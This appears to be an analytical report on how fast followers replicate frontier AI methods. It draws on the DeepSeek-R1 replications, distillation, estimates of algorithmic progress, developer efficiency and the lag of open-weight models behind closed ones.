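The last change follows from the formula for the advantage. If all attempts at a question get the same score, each score equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that question. This happens with more questions as training goes on.

Clipping limits how much a word's probability can rise in one round of training. With the limit, ε, at 0.2, a word with a probability of 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent, while a word at 90 percent can rise almost to certainty. The model therefore settles on familiar answers too early. To let unlikely words rise faster, the team raised the upper limit to 0.28.

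The 17-point gap between 30 and 47 is an imprecise measure of what DeepSeek left out. The ByteDance team trained on 17,000 mathematics problems, whereas DeepSeek also used code and science questions. DeepSeek also allowed longer attempts and, as the *Nature* version later disclosed, replaced the reference copy of the model every 400 steps. *DAPO* shows that a well-resourced team needed more than the published algorithm and could find the rest in about two months, but it does not establish that DeepSeek used the same fixes.

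*DAPO* needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek's run. Each step used 512 attempts in both runs, but the ByteDance team also generated attempts that it threw away, so it probably saved less than half the compute.

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the replication projects from roughly the first three months after R1's release. Some repeated the reinforcement learning, while others trained a model on R1's written solutions, which is called distillation. The table gives examples of each. The score for Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project from the Chinese company StepFun, comes from a controlled retest in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). The other scores are the developers' own.

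| Project | Starting model | Training | Date | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own test | Qwen2.5-32B | reinforcement learning, over 10,000 steps | January 2025 | 47.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | reinforcement learning (PPO), 129,000 problems | February 2025 | 19.7 |
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B | reinforcement learning, 17,000 problems | March 2025 | 50 |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | Qwen2.5-32B | 800,000 examples made with R1 | January 2025 | 72.6 |
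| Open-R1 (Hugging Face) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | R1's solutions to 220,000 problems | February 2025 | 36.7 |
| AM | Qwen2.5-32B | 1.4 million examples, many from R1 | March 2025 | 72.7 |

The reinforcement-learning replications that Zhang, Deng and colleagues list all have 32 billion parameters or fewer. These replications reproduced parts of DeepSeek's method in smaller models. No project in the survey rebuilt R1 at full size, perhaps because anyone could already download the original.

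All these projects also started from models that someone else had pre-trained. EleutherAI lacked the chips to pre-train a model as large as GPT-3, but a group working on reasoning in 2025 could download Qwen2.5 and pay only for the last stages of training. This explains part of the difference in speed between the two cases, regardless of the quality of the papers.

A fully open reasoning model, with public weights, training data and code, took longer. The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3, which has up to 32 billion parameters, in November 2025, ten months after R1. According to Epoch AI, it beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers used distillation as well as reinforcement learning, so it is not a pure test of the published method.

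### Retesting the gains

Hochlehnert and colleagues reran many of these models on the same software and hardware. Changing only the random seed, which affects the words a model picks, shifted results on small tests by 5 to 15 percentage points. On AIME, moving one model to a different computing cluster changed its score by up to 8 points. A single run can therefore make a useless change look like an improvement.

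Several groups had applied more reinforcement learning to the smallest model DeepSeek distilled from R1, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Without this extra training, the model scored 28.7 percent on AIME 2024 in the retest, close to the 28.9 DeepSeek had reported. The three versions of Open-RS scored between 28.9 and 31.3, which is no significant improvement, although their developers had claimed gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly, to 37.0, and it kept its lead on the 2025 questions. DeepSeek had said that reinforcement learning gives its distilled models significant further gains, but most outside groups could not achieve them.

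Hochlehnert and colleagues found clearer gains when reinforcement learning started from a model that had only been pre-trained. On MATH-500, a larger set of competition problems, a method called Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 64.3 to 79.4 percent, but Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 82.9 percent. Open-Reasoner-Zero was the exception, beating the instruction-tuned version of its base model on five of six tests.

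The results also suggest that the gains depend on the starting model. Reinforcement learning took the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba had given extra mathematical training, from 51.7 to 73.5 percent on MATH-500. The general Qwen2.5 of the same size went from 3.3 to only 12.0 percent. The comparison is loose because the two models had different training recipes. In January 2025, Lambert had already doubted that direct reinforcement learning would work on older base models that had seen no instruction-style examples, and he wrote that nobody really knew which traits of a base model mattered. If he was right, R1's method was easy to repeat partly because of traits the Qwen models already had.

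Distillation held up better. OpenThinker2, which outsiders trained on reasoning traces from larger models, scored 53.0 on AIME 2024 in the retest, compared with 52.3 for DeepSeek's own distilled model of about the same size. But OpenThinker2 did worse than its predecessor on three other tests, perhaps because its developers chose the data to suit particular benchmarks.

### What R1's outputs spread

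The experiments on Qwen2.5-32B come close to separating the effect of the paper from that of the released model. DeepSeek and ByteDance started from the same weights and reached 47 and 50 percent with reinforcement learning. Distillation, which trained the model on R1's solutions, reached 72.6 and 72.7 percent, more than 20 points higher than the published method achieved at this model size. Distillation required access to R1 but no knowledge of how DeepSeek had trained R1, whose licence allowed anyone to train on its outputs.

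Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview had also scored 50 percent, two months before R1's method was published. The R1 report therefore let outsiders openly reach a level that Alibaba had already reached privately with a model of the same size.

Distillation also needs little data. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples come to about 4 billion tokens. A project called s1 used only 1,000 carefully chosen questions with R1's solutions and reached 56.7 percent with a 32-billion-parameter model, although it started from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen. Smaller models retain less of the ability, as DeepSeek's own results on AIME 2024 show:

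| Model | Score (percent) |
|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8 |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 |
| Distilled, 14 billion | 69.7 |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5 |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 28.9 |

Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold. Judging by R1's distilled models, the reduction is several orders of magnitude on mathematics but only several-fold on graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI describes these models as learning from R1's full word probabilities, but DeepSeek reports training them only on written samples, which any user of R1 could generate. Epoch AI expects distillation to narrow a tenfold gap in compute without closing it, partly because distilled models tend to do worse outside the tested skills and partly because leading developers can withhold their best models.

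In 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using the same technique. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax could have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude, roughly 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. This estimate assumes 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each and does not measure how much MiniMax's models improved.

### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's models?

If R1 had learned from o1's outputs, its four-month lag would partly measure how quickly distillation works. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees at *Nature* that it had not deliberately done so for R1, but acknowledged that V3-Base had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's models.

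DeepSeek's account of the reasoning stage is plausible. The training text for V3-Base ends in July 2024, two months before o1 came out, and o1 hid the reasoning that a follower would most want to copy. DeepSeek says that R1-Zero learned to reason by trial and error and then supplied examples for R1. The ByteDance team got a similar effect from a different base model with the same method. Text from OpenAI's earlier models could still have made V3-Base a better starting point.

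Epoch AI also mentions attempts to trace a model's training data from the words it overuses. These suggest that DeepSeek switched at some point from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight the method deserves, because it has heard similar suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

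## How much of the catching up comes from shared methods, and how much from compute and staff?

Only a few developers tried to rebuild GPT-3 or o1, and they differed in methods, compute and staff. To separate these causes, researchers have compared hundreds of models and estimated how much of the improvement comes from training compute and how much from everything else.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

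Epoch AI published the best-known estimate in 2024. Its researchers collected data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted dozens of alternative equations relating each model's loss to its size, its amount of training text and its date. If a 2020 model had a lower loss than a 2018 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text, they attributed the difference to better methods. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months.

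With a halving every 8 months, reaching a given loss takes 2.8 times less compute after one year (2^(12/8)) and 8 times less after two. At the ends of the interval, the yearly reduction is 5.3 times and 1.8 times.

Epoch AI attributed 60 to 95 percent of the gains in performance to more compute and data, and only 5 to 40 percent to better methods. The ranges are wide partly because developers raised their budgets and improved their methods in the same years. The paper behind the estimate, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), estimated that the Transformer alone was equivalent to nearly two years of progress.

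In a February 2026 article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the paper's first author, gave a new best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Unlike the 2024 figure, this estimate includes the training stages after pre-training. Ho has little confidence in the exact number. The studies he reviewed have central estimates between 3 and 20 times a year, with error bars running from about 1.1 to 300.

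Some of these studies draw a line through the models that reach a given score with the least compute at successive dates. Each line has few models on it, so the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall 244-million-fold in a year. Other studies fit one equation to all the models, which assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Ho concedes that this assumption is false, and that correcting it could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower than one of his own papers found.

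Better data may explain more of the efficiency gains than better algorithms do. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew 10 times a year, the later model would be a million times more efficient, yet Ho finds their designs fairly similar. He thinks much of the difference comes from cleaner text and text written by other models. Distillation inflates the figures further, because researchers usually count the smaller model's compute but not its teacher's. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. But some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress, so Ho is not sure that data accounts for all of it.

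These figures include improvements whether developers read about them, discovered them independently, learned them from a new colleague or kept them secret. They therefore don't isolate the effect of publication, and at most give a rough upper limit on how much compute published methods could have saved.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

The 2024 estimate adds up to a 22,000-fold saving between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual improvements behind it. They took a small modern Transformer and replaced its components with older versions, one at a time. Most components saved less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, would give a 21.7-fold saving, but together they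 gave only 7.9-fold. Even with other researchers' estimates for improvements the team had not tested, the total stayed below 100-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. According to Epoch AI, an earlier version of their paper gave a compute-equivalent gain of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. In the revised paper, the gain is 7.9 at an easy loss target and 29 at a harder one. They extend the trend to 2023 budgets of about 10²² FLOP and attribute a factor of 352 to the move from LSTMs to early Transformers, 3.7 to DeepMind's Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and text, and 2.6 to everything else. Together these factors multiply to about 3,360, and the first two, which depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

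The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's number, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP. Small errors therefore matter. In a power law through the two earlier points, the gain grows as compute to the power 0.42 and reaches about 14,000 at 10²³ FLOP. If the true exponent is 10 percent lower, the gain is about 7,000, and if it is 10 percent higher, about 25,000. The conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues also gives a total of 6,930, while the revised paper gives 3,360 for the same period. They note that researchers have spent far less effort on tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, so the LSTM might scale better than their runs suggest.

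If the pattern holds, the same paper is more useful to a reader with more compute. A group with only enough compute for the smallest of these experiments would cut its compute about eightfold by switching to the Transformer, while a developer with a lot of compute for 2017 would cut it about 77-fold. Large developers may also need the paper less, because they are the most likely to find a scale-dependent method themselves. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that at today's scale even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM, so someone would soon have noticed.

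Much of the measured progress also comes from methods that followers already use. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that use a "mixture of experts", meaning that only part of the network works on each token. The series becomes about 63 percent more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but stays twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. Every serious follower already uses Transformers, so a high rate of progress since 2012 does not mean that a new entrant can make similar savings by reading the latest papers. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of a mixture of experts over an ordinary Transformer does grow with compute. If they are right, the series would show some progress even relative to an ordinary Transformer.

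### How much developers differ

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined how much of the difference between models comes from methods that only one developer has. They used the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They converted each score into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score corrected for guessing, and then estimated how the log-odds varied with training compute, period of release and developer.

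The period effect captures improvements that reached the whole field, and the developer effect captures lasting advantages of one company. The remainder is what the regression leaves unexplained for each model. The table shows how each component changed between two pairs of models. One pair is the best scorers at the start and end of the period. The models in the other pair both scored just over 15 percent, but the second used a fiftieth of the first one's compute.

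| Component | Best model, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Small model, from Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change in log-odds | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. In smaller models, shared progress and developers' own advantages contributed about equally and made up for having less compute. The most efficient developers needed up to 61 times less compute than the small developers in the sample. Compute efficiency also varied among a single company's models, by a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

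The frontier result depends on an estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which OpenAI has not confirmed. This estimate is eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4, a later model known for heavy use of compute. If GPT-4.5 used only a tenth of the estimated compute, compute would still contribute the most, but its contribution would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1, and the odd penalty of 1.3 for the model itself would shrink to about 0.5.

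Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last of their three periods. According to their coefficients, all of that gain came before mid-2024. When they include only the ten major developers, the same calculation gives a reduction of about 2.2-fold, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. Shared methods may therefore have helped small developers more than large ones, contrary to what scale-dependence would suggest, although the sample of major developers contains only 122 models.

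The developer effect, loosely called "secret sauce", also includes better engineers, better data and the use of stronger models as teachers, so part of what looks like a company's own technique may be distillation. Microsoft, which was about 60 times as efficient as small developers, may be an example, since its small Phi models relied on synthetic data. Most of the 809 models are variants of about 200 base models, many of them built on weights that someone else had released, so they don't represent 809 separate efforts.

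The data end in March 2025. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models because they could not measure how much compute these models use while answering. The main analysis relies on one benchmark, MMLU-Pro. In a repeat of the analysis with difficult mathematics questions, compute was again the dominant factor at the frontier, and shared progress gave an 11-fold gain.

### Can copying make up for a tenfold compute gap?

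Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In an April 2026 article for Epoch AI, Ho argued that followers so far behind on compute probably can't catch up by copying. If both sides adopt the same improvement, each gets more from its compute but the tenfold gap remains. To close the gap, copying would have to help the follower much more than the leader. Ho doubts that it does, because large developers also read the academic literature and can study open models as easily as anyone else. Followers still need to find out what works on their own systems, and MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

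Distillation is the exception because it mainly helps whoever is behind, but Ho thinks it probably isn't enough for a follower to catch up completely either. He does not rule out that a breakthrough could make that possible.

Yet the best open-weight models, most of which come from developers with less compute, are only months behind. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 93 days behind. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute compared models on hacking tasks and found that the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025.

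| Source | What the test measures | Lag in matching closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general capability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general capability | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | judging furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | general capability | about 3 months |

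A steady lag of a few months is compatible with Ho's argument, since the followers have not caught up. But the lag is shorter than algorithmic progress alone would produce. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the compute should be a year behind. At the 2024 estimate of a 2.8-fold fall each year, the lag should be more than two years.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is an example of the discrepancy. Epoch AI estimates that it used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh of Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5. It came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index to GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the error bars. Distillation could explain some of that speed, and so could training aimed at the benchmarks, which would fit the generally longer lags on the specialised tests in the table.

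These lags reflect all the ways a follower can catch up, from reading papers to hiring staff, and benchmark scores don't show how much each contributed. Compute alone does not explain the lags. Amazon, one of the world's largest owners of data centres, released the leading American open-weight model, Ergo, in December 2026. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 175 days behind at release, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, released a month earlier, was 64 days behind.

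The lags also leave out models that only their developers can use. Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The omission affects followers too, because they can catch up without releasing their weights, as Meta did with Muse Spark. That model scored 155 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, three points higher than Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 from the same month.

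### What employees know and take with them

A lag can be many months longer when counted from a lab's private work instead of its release. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders say that OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. They also date the work behind o1 to November 2023 at the latest. If they are right, DeepSeek matched o1 about 14 months after OpenAI had the method, rather than the four months counted from o1's first release.

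Buck, the essay's main author, tried to estimate the value of what employees at a leading AI company know. He asked how far in advance he would have to learn what he would later find out as an outsider for that to be as useful as a job at such a company. His median guess is 2.5 months, similar to the median view of the company staff he asked. This is an informal judgement about information that helps make AI safe, and he considers algorithms the least important part of that information. He is also unusually well connected and already hears a good deal of gossip. The figure does not measure how much time a follower saves by hiring one of the leader's engineers.

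According to the essay, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. Some of DeepMind's strongest rivals therefore learned little from the paper, but it gave groups such as EleutherAI a result they could hardly have afforded to find themselves, since it took over 400 training runs.

Epoch AI notes that some researchers have left OpenAI for the French developer Mistral, which has less compute, but that many others go from universities to the richest companies. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for the cost of living, the American companies pay about twice as much. Ho guesses that the higher pay is part of why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

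There is much less evidence on staff movement than on compute. Neither Ho nor Buck and Anders count how many people changed employers, or compare followers that hired from the leader with followers that did not. Their accounts make it plausible that employees carry methods between companies, but we can't estimate from them how many months this saves.

### Could AI agents replace scarce expertise?

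Cottier ranked expertise as the second-largest obstacle to rebuilding GPT-3, after compute. AI agents that can turn a published description into working software would make expertise less of an obstacle. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a similar ability in computer security. It found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

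Rebuilding a training method is in one respect harder to automate than attacking a browser, because an agent can test an attack cheaply but may need a long and expensive training run to find out whether it has reconstructed a method correctly. Followers would still need the compute for those runs. Leading companies can also run more copies of better models on their own research. In April 2026, Ho judged that this advantage was perhaps noticeable but not decisive. He expected it to grow within a few years, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.
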